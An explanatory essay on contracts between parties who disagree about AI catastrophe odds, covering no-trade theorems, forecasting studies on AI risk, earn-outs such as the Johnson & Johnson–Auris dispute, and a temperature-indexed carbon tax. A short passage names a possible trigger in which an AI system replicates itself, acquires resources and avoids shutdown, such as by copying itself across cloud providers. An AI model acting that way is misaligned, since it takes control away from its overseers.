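# Belief-contingent contracts between parties with different priors about AI catastrophe

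## How two parties who disagree about a risk can both gain from a deal

A belief-contingent contract is an agreement in which duties or payments depend on a future event whose probability the parties disagree about. Businesses have long used such agreements. For example, if the buyer of a company doubts the seller's sales forecast, the buyer can promise an extra payment that is due only if sales meet the forecast. The seller trusts the forecast and so values the promise at close to the full payment, while the buyer expects it to cost almost nothing.

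Artificial intelligence (AI) is a natural candidate for the same approach because opinions about its dangers vary widely. Some researchers see a substantial chance that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity this century. Others put the chance far below one in a hundred. People who disagree this much will seldom agree to restrict AI now, but they might agree to restrict it if a specified warning sign appears. The side that doubts the danger does not expect the sign to appear, so it expects to give up little by making the promise.

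A contract's trigger is the event that makes an obligation binding or a payment due. A party's prior is the probability it assigns to an event before the evidence at issue arrives. Parties have a common prior if they would assign the same probabilities given the same information, so that any disagreement between them comes from a difference in what they know. The worried party is the one that assigns a higher probability to the trigger, or to the catastrophe behind it, and the other party is the sceptic.

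### A worked example

Suppose two states disagree about whether an AI system will pass an agreed test of dangerous capability in the next five years. The worried state thinks the chance is 20%, and the sceptical state thinks it is 1%. They discuss a contract under which the worried state pays a sum today and the sceptical state promises to halt some of its AI training if a system passes the test. A halt would cost the sceptical state $100 billion.

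The sceptic sees a 1% chance that it will have to halt, at a cost of 100. Its expected cost is therefore 0.01 × 100 = 1, and it accepts any payment above that. The worried state puts the chance at 20%, so if the halt is worth 150 to it, it will pay up to 0.20 × 150 = 30. At a price of 15, the sceptic expects to gain 14 and the worried state expects to gain 15.

If the worth of the halt falls to 60, the worried state will still pay up to 12 and the sceptic will still accept 1, so the two can sign. But the halt costs the sceptic 100 and is worth only 60 to the worried state. If both states held the same probability p, the sceptic would ask for at least 100p and the worried state would offer at most 60p, so they could not agree at any p above zero. A deal that no shared probability could make attractive to both sides is a pure bet.

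| Worth of the halt to the worried state | Prices both accept at 20% and 1% | Prices both accept if they share 1% | Prices both accept if they share 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 1.5 | 20 to 30 |
| 60 | 1 to 12 | none | none |

A price both parties would accept exists whenever p_w × V is greater than p_s × C, where V is what the halt is worth to the worried state, C is what it costs the sceptic, and p_w and p_s are their respective probabilities. If p_w is twenty times p_s, the worried state would buy a halt worth only 6 to it even though the halt costs the sceptic 100, so strong disagreement can lead the two to agree on a very wasteful promise.

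The timing of the payment matters as much as its size. If the worried state paid only when the trigger fired, the sceptic would want at least 100 and the worried state would offer at most 150, or 60, whatever either thought of the odds, because the payment and the halt would happen in the same circumstance. Disagreement helps only because the two happen in different circumstances. The states could widen the range of acceptable payments by making the payment due only if five years pass without the trigger firing. The worried state, which sees an 80% chance of having to pay, would then promise up to 30 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5, while the sceptic would want just over 1.

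This arithmetic assumes that the sceptic will halt, so it leaves out counterparty risk (the chance that the other side cannot or will not perform). It also assumes that neither state can tamper with the test or its reporting, so it leaves out moral hazard.

### Insurance, scarcity and disagreement

Most contracts on uncertain events do not require the parties to disagree about the odds. Suppose a homeowner has $250,000 of wealth, $200,000 of it in the house, and both owner and insurer put the chance of a fire that destroys the house at 1%. The expected loss is $2,000. If the owner's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common way to model someone who values each further dollar less than the last, the owner would pay up to about $3,990 for full cover. The insurer spreads the risk over thousands of houses, cares only about the average, and profits from any premium above $2,000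 plus its running costs. Both sides gain because their attitudes to risk differ, even if both have the odds exactly right.

Two parties who agree on the odds and bear risk equally well can also gain from a deal if a resource matters more to one of them in a particular circumstance. An office block and a hospital may both expect a power cut with 5% probability. The hospital will pay for a claim on the office's generator during the cut, because electricity is then worth far more to the hospital than to the office. The two states can gain in the same way if the halt brings one a benefit of 150 and the other a loss of 100. At any shared probability p, signing creates an expected surplus of 50p.

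The rest of the gain comes from disagreement. With the halt worth 150, the two states together expect to gain 29, which is 30 minus 1. If both gave the trigger a 1% chance, the gain would fall to 0.5, and if both gave it 20%, the gain would fall to 10. With the halt worth 60, the joint expected gain is 11, and all of it depends on their disagreement. An outsider who gave the trigger a 5% chance would calculate a joint loss of 2, and any other single probability above zero also yields a loss. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues that a trade everyone welcomes is weaker evidence of improvement when the traders' beliefs differ, and economists have proposed several tests for whether such gains are real.

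### What an offer gives away

The example so far assumes that neither state revises its probability while they bargain. But the sceptic may have reached 1% because it has evidence the other state lacks, such as unpublished test results from its own laboratories. In that case, its willingness to accept 15 for promising a halt that would cost 100 ought to make the worried state reconsider its own higher probability.

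The economic literature on this problem starts from a result in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event (the probabilities they hold after taking in their private information) are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

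To prove this, let R be the smallest event that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's information divides R into cells, each a set of circumstances that person cannot tell apart. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability for the event they are assessing is q, that probability must be q in every cell. The prior probability of the event within R is an average over the cells, so it is also q. The second person's information divides R differently, but averaging over those cells gives the second person's probability in the same way. Both people have the same prior and the same R, so their probabilities must be equal.

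Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended this result from opinions to trades. They begin with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the season and wonders whether to speculate on it. Suppose the traders have already made every exchange that suits them given their priors. Anyone who now proposes a trade can only be hoping to bet at an advantage, and the others' willingness to accept is evidence that the bet is bad for someone. Milgrom and Stokey proved that if the traders dislike risk or are indifferent to it, and it is common knowledge that a trade is feasible and acceptable to all, then every trader is indifferent between that trade and none. If all of them strictly dislike risk, they do not trade. Results of this kind are called no-trade theorems. They show that private information alone gives rational parties with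 a common prior no reason to trade.

A small example from the same work shows the unravelling. Two people with the same prior consider a one-dollar bet at even odds, which the first wins if an event happens and the second wins if it does not. The evidence can take five forms, and neither person can distinguish all of them.

| Evidence | Prior: event happens | Prior: event does not happen | What the first person knows | What the second person knows |
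|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the evidence is 3. The first person, who knows only that it is 3 or 4, computes a two-in-three chance that the event happens. The second, who knows only that it is 2 or 3, computes a two-in-three chance that it does not. Both want the bet, and if they are naive they make it.

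Now suppose each person considers what the other's willingness to bet reveals. If the evidence were 1, the second person would know the event was likely and refuse. So if the first person sees "1 or 2" and the second is willing to bet, the evidence must be 2, where the event fails three times out of four, and the first person refuses too. By the same reasoning, the second person refuses on seeing "4 or 5", because the first would have turned down the bet at 5, and 4 is a losing case for the second person. Both accept only when the evidence is 3. Each had thought the odds were two to one in their favor, but at 3 the event is a coin toss, so the bet is worth nothing to either and even a slight dislike of risk would stop it.

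That chain of inference is hard for people who never speak to each other. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, modelled a conversation between them instead. They grant that two people with different probabilities can design a bet that offers each a positive expected value. But if the two share a prior and each knows what sort of information the other might have, discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable. If two states' estimates of 20% and 1% came from a common prior and different secret information, the gap would close as they talked.

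Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem allows traders to have different priors on an event. It requires their beliefs to be concordant, meaning that they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were coming, and how likely if it were not. Trade stops because the traders have already made every worthwhile exchange on their priors before the news arrives. Two states that have never signed a contract about dangerous AI have not made those exchanges, so their first contract can rest on different priors without contradicting the theorem. The theorem bears on whether they would want to add to the contract after each received private news. If the news is public but they interpret it differently, one taking a passed test as a sign of danger and the other as a quirk of the test, the news can itself lead to further trade.

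### Whether reasonable parties can start from different priors

A first contract of that kind requires the parties to have different priors, and many economists doubt that rational people can. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, framed the case for allowing different priors as a question about consistency. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, each decision-maker has their own utilities and probabilities, and both are derived in the same way. Economists readily accept that utilities are personal, and Morris asked why they don't accept the same about probabilities. A second argument is that, by Aumann's theorem, people who shared a prior could not knowingly go on disagreeing about anything once their opinions were common knowledge, yet people who seem perfectly rational do that all the time.

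In *The Common Priors Assumption*, Fey and Ramsay (2005) defended the standard view against Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, two political scientists who had explained wars by states' differing priors. They first argue that a common prior permits more disagreement than its critics think. In their example, there are six equally likely circumstances, and country A would win a war against country B only in the first two. The true circumstance is 2. A knows only that it is 2 or 6, so it puts its chance of victory at one half. B knows only that it is 2, 5 or 6, so it puts A's chance at one third. When both learn that it is not 6, A becomes certain of victory and B raises its estimate to one half, so the same fact widens their disagreement even though both are rational and share a prior.

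Their second point is harder to answer. They ask what a difference in priors could be if education, culture and life experience all count as information. They think that saying states fight because their priors differ is about as informative as saying that states fight because they like to. Mailath and Samuelson (2019) make a related complaint in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, that models with different priors place almost no restriction on how one person's beliefs relate to another's and so can accommodate nearly anything.

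These are good objections to different priors as an explanation, but they have less force for someone drafting a contract, who needs the disagreement to last and doesn't need to explain its origin. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) examined whether enough shared experience will bring two people to agree. It will if they are certain what each signal means. If they are also unsure how to interpret the signals, then in the model they can watch the same endless stream of evidence and never agree. There are also other ways around the no-trade result. Galanis (2025) notes in a literature review that economists have relaxed the assumption of common knowledge and have studied traders with limited reasoning ability or an aversion to unknown odds.

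The worried state cannot tell whether the sceptic's 1% comes from its prior or from private information. The simplest models leave out this difficulty because, as Hanson (2006) points out, they treat every agent's prior as common knowledge. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris) considers two people who have both different priors and private information. Each will bet for or against the event if the odds are good enough, but there is a range of odds in between at which each refuses to bet either way. This result requires signals that vary smoothly, and it fails when there are only finitely many. It gives the worried state a reason to stop some way short of 30.

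Both sides also have a reason to bluff. The price could be anywhere between 1 and 30, so the worried state would like to seem less worried than it is, and the sceptic less sceptical. *Bargaining over bets* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2009) studies how much of the gain from a bet two parties can realise when their priors are private. If each side bluffs enough, they may fail to sign a contract that both would have welcomed.

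The deal still appeals to both sides if, after each has seen the other accept the price and revised its own probability accordingly, the worried state's probability times V exceeds the price and the sceptic's probability times C is below it. At a price of 15, with the halt worth 150, the worried state must stay above 10% and the sceptic below 15%. The two could even come to agree completely, provided they settled on a probability between those figures. With the halt worth 60 and a price of 6, the worried state must stay above 10% and the sceptic below 6%, so the pure bet fails if they agree on any probability. The condition is easiest to meet when each side has known the other's view and reasons for years, so that neither learns anything from the offer, and hardest when one side has test results that the other has not seen.

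### How much disagreement about AI survives discussion

One study comes close to testing that condition, since it exposed each side to far more of the other's reasoning than an offer would. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that found large disagreements between domain experts and generalist forecasters about risks to humanity. It followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

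For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were domain experts suggested by the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept world output under a trillion dollars a year, or population under one million, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

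| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, partly because of events outside the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group understood the other's arguments and could summarise them well. If the halt is worth 150 in the two-state example, the closing medians give a range of acceptable prices from 0.12 to 30, compared with 0.10 to 37.5 before the eight weeks. The range narrowed by about a fifth.

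This evidence is limited because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, there were only 22 of them, and none had to back a forecast with money. More important, the participants argued mostly from public material. Milgrom and Stokey's reasoning applies much more strongly to a government or an AI company that holds unpublished evaluations, because it is in the same position as the grain trader with the private crop report. The collaboration also cannot show why the gap lasted. By Aumann's theorem, rational people whose forecasts are common knowledge and still differ must have different priors. The participants may have had different priors, or some of them may not have been reasoning as the theorem requires, and either would make them willing to sign a contract.

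The search for cruxes bears more directly on how to choose a trigger. A crux was a question, usually one that would resolve by 2030, whose answer would move a group's forecast as much as possible. The best crux for closing the gap between the two groups was whether an evaluator like ARC Evals, a testing organisation since renamed METR, would find an AI system able to replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A safety contract might use such a finding as its trigger. The institute estimated that the answer would narrow the gap for the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

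The institute illustrated the strength of the better cruxes with a typical case for each side. A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% gives the crux event a 20% chance of occurring, and would move to 3.4% if it occurred and 0.4% if it did not. Even after more than tripling their estimate, this person would remain a sceptic. If the sceptical state likewise still thinks catastrophe very unlikely when the trigger fires, it faces a halt that costs 100 and that it believes achieves almost nothing. It has already received the up-front payment, so it has little reason of its own to carry out the halt when the contract requires it.

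The parties can disagree about V, the value of a halt to the worried state, as well as about the probability of the trigger. Suppose the worried state thinks that training past the trigger carries a 15% risk of a loss it values at 1,000, and that a halt would remove the risk. V could then be 150. A sceptic might reject the 15% but agree that the test will probably be passed. The worked example relies on the sceptic expecting to lose little by promising to halt, but this sceptic would expect to have to keep the promise. A good trigger has to be an event whose probability the parties disagree about in advance, and disagreement about eventual catastrophe does not guarantee that.

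The wording of the trigger also matters. One reader of the institute's summary was unsure what it meant to require that a system avoid deactivation "in the wild". It could mean keeping spare copies of itself with several cloud providers, or being able to break into secured private computing clusters, which is far harder. Two parties could sign a contract with different interpretations of this requirement and discover the difference only when one claimed that the trigger had been met.

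The groups' deeper differences concerned how long AI will take to far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Both groups also thought they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. When the question was widened to cover the next thousand years and other severe harms, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. That leaves almost no disagreement on which to base a contract about the broader outcome.

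Newer surveys show about the same extremes, though all are imperfect measures. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers in February 2026 from people due to attend a summit on existential security. The 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on the survey observed that people who dismiss the risk do not go to such summits. Another commenter recalled that forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 in the 2022 tournament ranged from under one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

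Surveys of wider samples give different results, partly because they ask different questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the researchers who answered a poll by the group AI Impacts put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was among the roughly 20,000 people invited, but he declined because so many of the questions seemed to him to assume the doomers' point of view. A team at University College London instead used an open question to ask more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worries them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk was not the main answer. The two findings are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about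 something else. However, only the first kind of question yields a number that a contract could use.

Even a numerical forecast can be misleading. In *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a standing panel of AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. This needed correcting, because 23% was the share of panellists whom the average expert expected to judge, in 2030, that the rapid scenario had come closest to the truth.

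The most recent study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), examines arguments rather than probabilities. It used a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has interviewed many AI researchers. The study found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. When optimists were paired with pessimists, 82% of the pairs held incompatible conclusions, compared with 37% on employment and 26% on human relationships. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether the world could recover from a failure. The first disagreement could lead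 two parties to assign probabilities of 20% and 1% to the same trigger. The second is about how much a halt would be worth once the trigger had fired.

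## Earn-outs: how company buyers and sellers trade on disagreement

An earn-out is part of a company's purchase price that the buyer pays only if the business meets a stated target by a deadline after the sale. *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will 2024), a Delaware court ruling, explains that an earn-out makes the buyer less likely to overpay for a company with an uncertain future, but that the seller may lose the extra payment after handing over control of the business that has to earn it. Companies have signed thousands of these contracts, so there is good evidence on what happens afterward.

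### A sale that no fixed price allows

Suppose a small company is waiting for a regulator to approve its only product. If the regulator approves it within three years, the company will be worth $100 million to its owner and $120 million to a larger firm that already has a sales force. If not, it will be worth $20 million to the owner and $30 million to the larger firm. The owner puts the chance of approval at 80%, and the larger firm puts it at 30%.

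The owner values the company at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 and will not sell for less. The larger firm values it at 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 30 = 57 and will not pay more. No fixed price suits both. The company is worth more to the larger firm whether or not approval comes, so they could agree on a price if they agreed on the odds.

Suppose the buyer offers 25 up front and another 80 if approval comes in time. The owner expects to receive 25 + 0.8 × 80 = 89, and the buyer expects to pay 25 + 0.3 × 80 = 49, so both accept. Both sides gain whoever is right about the odds, so this is not a pure bet. They could also agree on a smaller payment up front and a larger one on approval.

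| Contract ($ million) | If approved: seller's gain, buyer's gain | If not approved: seller's gain, buyer's gain | What the seller expects to gain | What the buyer expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 now, 80 on approval | 5, 15 | 5, 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 now, 115 on approval | 20, 0 | −15, 25 | 13 | 17.5 |

Both sides expect more from the second contract because it adds a pure bet to the sale. The bet also changes the buyer's incentives. Approval makes the company worth 90 more to the buyer. Under the first contract, the buyer must pay 80 if approval comes by the deadline, and would save that 80 if it came a month late. Under the second, the buyer must pay 115, which is more than the 90 gained, so the buyer, who now runs the company, does better if the regulator refuses approval. An earn-out that exploits the disagreement more fully therefore gives the buyer a stronger reason to miss the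 target.

One advantage of a large contingent payment is that it discourages bluffing. An owner who privately put the chance of approval at 10% would refuse the second contract, because they would value it at only 16.5 and the company at 28. *Earnouts in Corporate Acquisitions* (2018) describes this as financial economists' signalling explanation, in which sellers with good companies accept contingent pay to show their confidence, and sellers who know their companies are weak find it too costly to copy them.

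### What negotiation research recommends

Max Bazerman and James Gillespie made a general case for contingent contracts in *Betting on the Future* (1999), a *Harvard Business Review* article. They argued that such contracts turn a difference of opinion into the basis of an agreement, cancel out negotiators' biases and expose deceit. They also expected the contracts to share risk between the parties, reduce the advantage of the better-informed side and motivate people to keep their promises. They accepted that contingent contracts do not suit every negotiation.

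*Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a builder who insists that two months is enough to finish a room. The customer suspects that the builder is too ambitious or lying. A deduction for lateness would resolve the disagreement, since an honest and competent builder would expect never to pay it. *Contingent Contract*, also from the Program on Negotiation, adds that the penalty or reward must be large enough to keep the other party on target. This works for the builder, who controls the work and bears the penalty. In an earn-out, the seller wants the target met, but the buyer controls the work and saves money if the target is missed, so a larger payment can make success less likely.

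People also have to think of the contract in the first place. Kray, Lind and Thompson varied negotiators' relationships and their accountability for the result in a laboratory experiment for *It's a Bet!* (2005). They argued that negotiators build contingent agreements when they explore many ways of using their differences, and that they are less likely to do so when concern for the relationship and concern about accountability are out of balance. Their work addresses whether parties reach a contingent deal, but not whether they later honour it.

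### How often buyers use earn-outs, and how often they pay

The best current figures come from SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents selling shareholders after a deal closes. Its *2026 M&A Deal Terms Study* (Wallen, 2026) covers more than 2,300 purchases of private companies, together worth $569 billion, that closed between 2020 and 2025. The firm's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) breaks down the use of earn-outs by type of deal.

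| Type of deal | Share with an earn-out, 2014–2022 | Share with an earn-out, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All except life sciences | 17% | 24% |
| Biotechnology and pharmaceuticals | 72% | 78% |
| Healthcare services | 26% | 37% |
| Technology | 14% | 22% |
| Worth $50 million or less, except life sciences | 23% | 30% |
| Worth over $750 million, except life sciences | 5% | 6% |

The law firm Fasken, in *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026), called the 24% a small comeback. Jackson Walker's *Earnouts in M&A Transactions* (2020) gives a similar rate for 2018–19, about 27% of 151 deals. About 60% of those earn-outs depended on revenue or some measure of earnings.

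Buyers use earn-outs most where a company's value is hard to judge. Drug companies are the clearest case, because their worth can depend on a single approval. *Earnouts: The Effects of Adverse Selection and Agency Costs on Acquisition Techniques* found earn-outs more common when the company for sale is small, private and in a different industry from the buyer. Cain, Denis and Denis (2011), in *Earnouts*, found that the size of the payment, the measure of success and the period it covered varied widely. The pattern suggests that the parties tailor the terms to uncertainty about value. An earlier version of *Earnouts* also linked the terms to how closely the buyer merges the company into its own business after the deal.

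These figures do not show how often people trade on different priors, because a doubtful buyer may simply know less than the seller. In addition, *Financing Acquisitions with Earnouts* found that buyers who use earn-outs are significantly more likely to be financially constrained, so for some of them the earn-out works as a loan from the seller.

Sellers collect much less than the maximum. In a sample of 100 deals outside life sciences that closed between 2021 and mid-2024, SRS Acquiom found that buyers had paid something in 59% of deals but had paid only 21% of the possible money to date. In nearly 350 life-sciences deals since 2008, buyers had paid 19% of the money for milestones already due. If the chance of approval in the worked example were 21%, a seller who signed the second contract would end up, on average, about $8 million worse off than one who kept the company.

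Low payouts could mean that sellers are too optimistic, that buyers neglect the targets, or that the parties set some targets as long shots. SRS Acquiom's summary gives no rate of disputes, and court records would understate it because parties can settle in private. A lawsuit can show which explanation applies to a single deal.

### Johnson & Johnson and Auris Health

In February 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, a start-up that made surgical robots. J&J was developing a robot of its own, Verb, which was well behind schedule. According to Will, J&J first offered $3 billion at closing and up to $2 billion in earn-outs, and Auris asked for $3.9 billion and $3.5 billion. They settled on $3.4 billion at closing and up to $2.35 billion in earn-outs.

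The earn-outs depended on ten milestones, which the Delaware Supreme Court listed in its opinion, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026). Two were sales targets. The other eight required 510(k) clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which a manufacturer gets by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For the largest of the eight, Johnson & Johnson would pay $400 million if Auris's newer robot, iPlatform, was cleared for two kinds of abdominal surgery by the end of 2021.

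Auris feared that J&J would favour Verb, so it negotiated two protections. J&J promised to put as much effort into the milestones as it usually put into its own "priority" devices. It also promised not to take any action intended to avoid an earn-out, and not to consider the cost of the earn-outs in its business decisions.

Within days of closing, J&J began comparing the two robots head to head. Eight surgeons tried seven demanding procedures on each, and more than 80 Auris staff left their planned work to prepare a prototype only months old. J&J judged iPlatform the better robot, then merged the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team. J&J forecast internally that combining them would cause a year's delay. When its chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that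 the figure improved after considering what would happen to the contingent payment. Gorsky approved the plan. In April 2020 J&J wrote the milestones down to zero and recorded a gain of about $984 million, and it never paid any of the earn-outs.

Johnson & Johnson's *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025) gives a different account, in which J&J invested heavily and the project suffered from technical problems and a change in FDA policy. Will found that the technical problems were expected and solvable, and that J&J had come up with this defence only after the lawsuit began. Will ruled that J&J had broken both promises.

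Nobody could know whether iPlatform would have won clearance if J&J had kept its word, so Will calculated damages from the probabilities each side had written down before signing. These averaged 75% for the $400 million milestone and 80% for five others worth $150 million each, which gives 0.75 × 400 + 0.80 × 750 = $900 million. Fraud damages and interest brought the total to just over $1 billion.

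The fraud concerned a $100 million milestone for Auris's other robot, which depended on a J&J catheter. Gorsky told Auris the payment was so certain that J&J regarded it as effectively up front. A patient had recently died in a trial of the catheter and the FDA was investigating, but J&J did not tell Auris until after closing. The two sides had no disagreement to trade on, since both had put the chance of success at 85%. After discounting for delay, Auris's adviser valued the payment at $58 million and J&J valued it at nearly $64 million, so on their own figures both would have been better off with an immediate payment of $60 million. Auris accepted a contingent payment because J&J had information that Auris lacked.

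The Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling but reversed the award for the first milestone. *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2026) puts that award at $300 million. In August 2019 the FDA had announced that new robots like iPlatform would need a form of approval other than 510(k). Will had held that J&J had an implied duty to seek that approval. LeGrow disagreed, because the contract named only 510(k) and the parties could have foreseen the change. The FDA had told Auris months before signing that it was unclear whether 510(k) was appropriate. The final judgment came to about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm.

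The Program on Negotiation recommends contingent contracts partly because they remove the need to renegotiate when a surprise occurs. In this case, a surprise cost the sellers $300 million because the contract did not provide for it. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) relays advice to plan for a regulator dropping or replacing the approval named in the contract. A contract triggered by a named AI test would need the same protection, because evaluators revise and retire their tests.

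### What rival AI developers and states would lack

Auris's former shareholders won because a court could make J&J reveal its reasoning. The two sides produced over 1.5 million documents, and the finance chief's remark about the contingent payment was among the most damaging evidence. AI companies under one legal system could rely on a court with similar powers, as Microsoft and OpenAI could when they signed a contract with a clause on artificial general intelligence. But if one state suspects another of hiding a test result, no court can order a search of the other's laboratories.

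The FDA decided whether to clear a robot, so J&J could slow the work but could not fake the outcome. AI developers have more control, because they run many tests themselves and decide how much access outsiders get. In the earlier example of two states, the sceptic has already received 15 and would lose 100 if a system passed the test. It could avoid that loss by postponing testing until the five years were over or by submitting a weaker version of the system. It might also keep its systems below the threshold, which would give the worried state much of what it wanted without a halt. The contract therefore has to penalise the sceptic for evading the test but not for holding back the capability, and outsiders can tell which it is doing only if they have access to the systems.

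Money was also an adequate remedy for Auris's shareholders, even though the final judgment came almost seven years after closing. A party worried about AI catastrophe wants training to stop when the contract's trigger condition is met. Damages paid seven years later would be a poor substitute, and they would be worthless after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Finally, the seller in an earn-out usually leaves the market, while rival developers and states go on competing. If one of them has to halt, the other gains an advantage. A worried developer therefore has a commercial reason to claim that the trigger has fired, and the sceptic has reason to suspect that the worry was always a pretext.

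## A carbon tax tied to measured temperature

In climate policy, too, some supporters of carbon taxes suspect that sceptics privately expect dangerous warming and are protecting investments in oil and coal, while some sceptics suspect that supporters would want the tax whatever the climate did. Ross McKitrick, an economist at the University of Guelph in Ontario, designed a tax meant to expose bluffing on either side. The rate would follow measured temperature, so people who really expected rapid warming would expect a high tax, and people who really doubted it would expect a low one.

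### The formula and the tax each side would expect

McKitrick (2007), in *Calling the Carbon Bluff*, set the rate with one line of arithmetic:

tax per tonne, in US dollars = 20 × T

T is a temperature anomaly, the number of degrees Celsius by which a temperature exceeds its average over a reference period, here 1979 to 1998. It covers the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, between 20 degrees north and 20 degrees south. Two teams estimate it from satellite data, one at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) and one at Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) in California. The formula averages their estimates over the previous three years. As of May 2007, the teams' three-year averages were 0.18°C and 0.29°C, so T was 0.235 and the tax would have started at $4.70. Each government would recalculate the rate every year, use all the revenue to cut other taxes, and set no cap on emissions.

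McKitrick chose the tropical troposphere because climate models predict that greenhouse gases will warm it about twice as fast as the surface. McKitrick also says that only greenhouse gases would cause this pattern. Climate scientists dispute that, because moist air releases heat as it rises, so tropical surface warming from any cause should be stronger higher up.

Projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, implied that the tropical troposphere would warm by 0.2 to 1.2°C per decade. A doubter could point out that it had warmed by only about 0.08°C over the previous ten years, or cite solar scientists who expected cooling.

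| Expectation in 2007 | Change in tax per decade | Tax in 2027 | Tax in 2050 | Tax in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer, fastest IPCC warming | +$24 | $53 | $108 | $228 |
| Believer, slowest IPCC warming | +$4 | $13 | $22 | $42 |
| Doubter, recent trend continues | +$1.60 | $8 | $12 | $20 |
| Doubter, cooling begins | falls | $0 | possibly a subsidy | possibly a subsidy |

Most of the disagreement is about the top row. Someone who accepts the IPCC's projections but expects the slowest warming would predict a 2027 tax only $5 higher than the doubter does, so the deal offers that person little.

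The 2007 article also uses units inconsistently. It sets the tax per tonne of carbon but gives the 2100 figure as over $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon produces about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $228 per tonne of carbon is about $62 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Two parties who read the rule differently would be agreeing to costs that differ almost fourfold.

### Agreeing on a rule instead of a forecast

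McKitrick argues that people can tie a policy to the outcome they disagree about. They can disagree about what the temperature will be as long as they agree on what the tax should be at each temperature. If the tax then rises, McKitrick argues, the increase will have been justified.

Tying the tax to measured temperature avoids a weakness in the contract between the two states, where the sceptic could see the trigger condition met and still doubt the danger. A climate sceptic who saw the tropics warm by 1°C in a decade would have been wrong about the quantity in dispute. They could still say the warming was natural or harmless, but they would have lost their main reason for expecting a low tax.

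McKitrick and Lee (2017) modelled voter support for carbon taxes in *Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule*. In their model, support for a fixed tax weakens as voters' opinions about future warming diverge, while a tax indexed to temperature wins a majority however much they disagree. The result is somewhat robust to voters misstating their beliefs.

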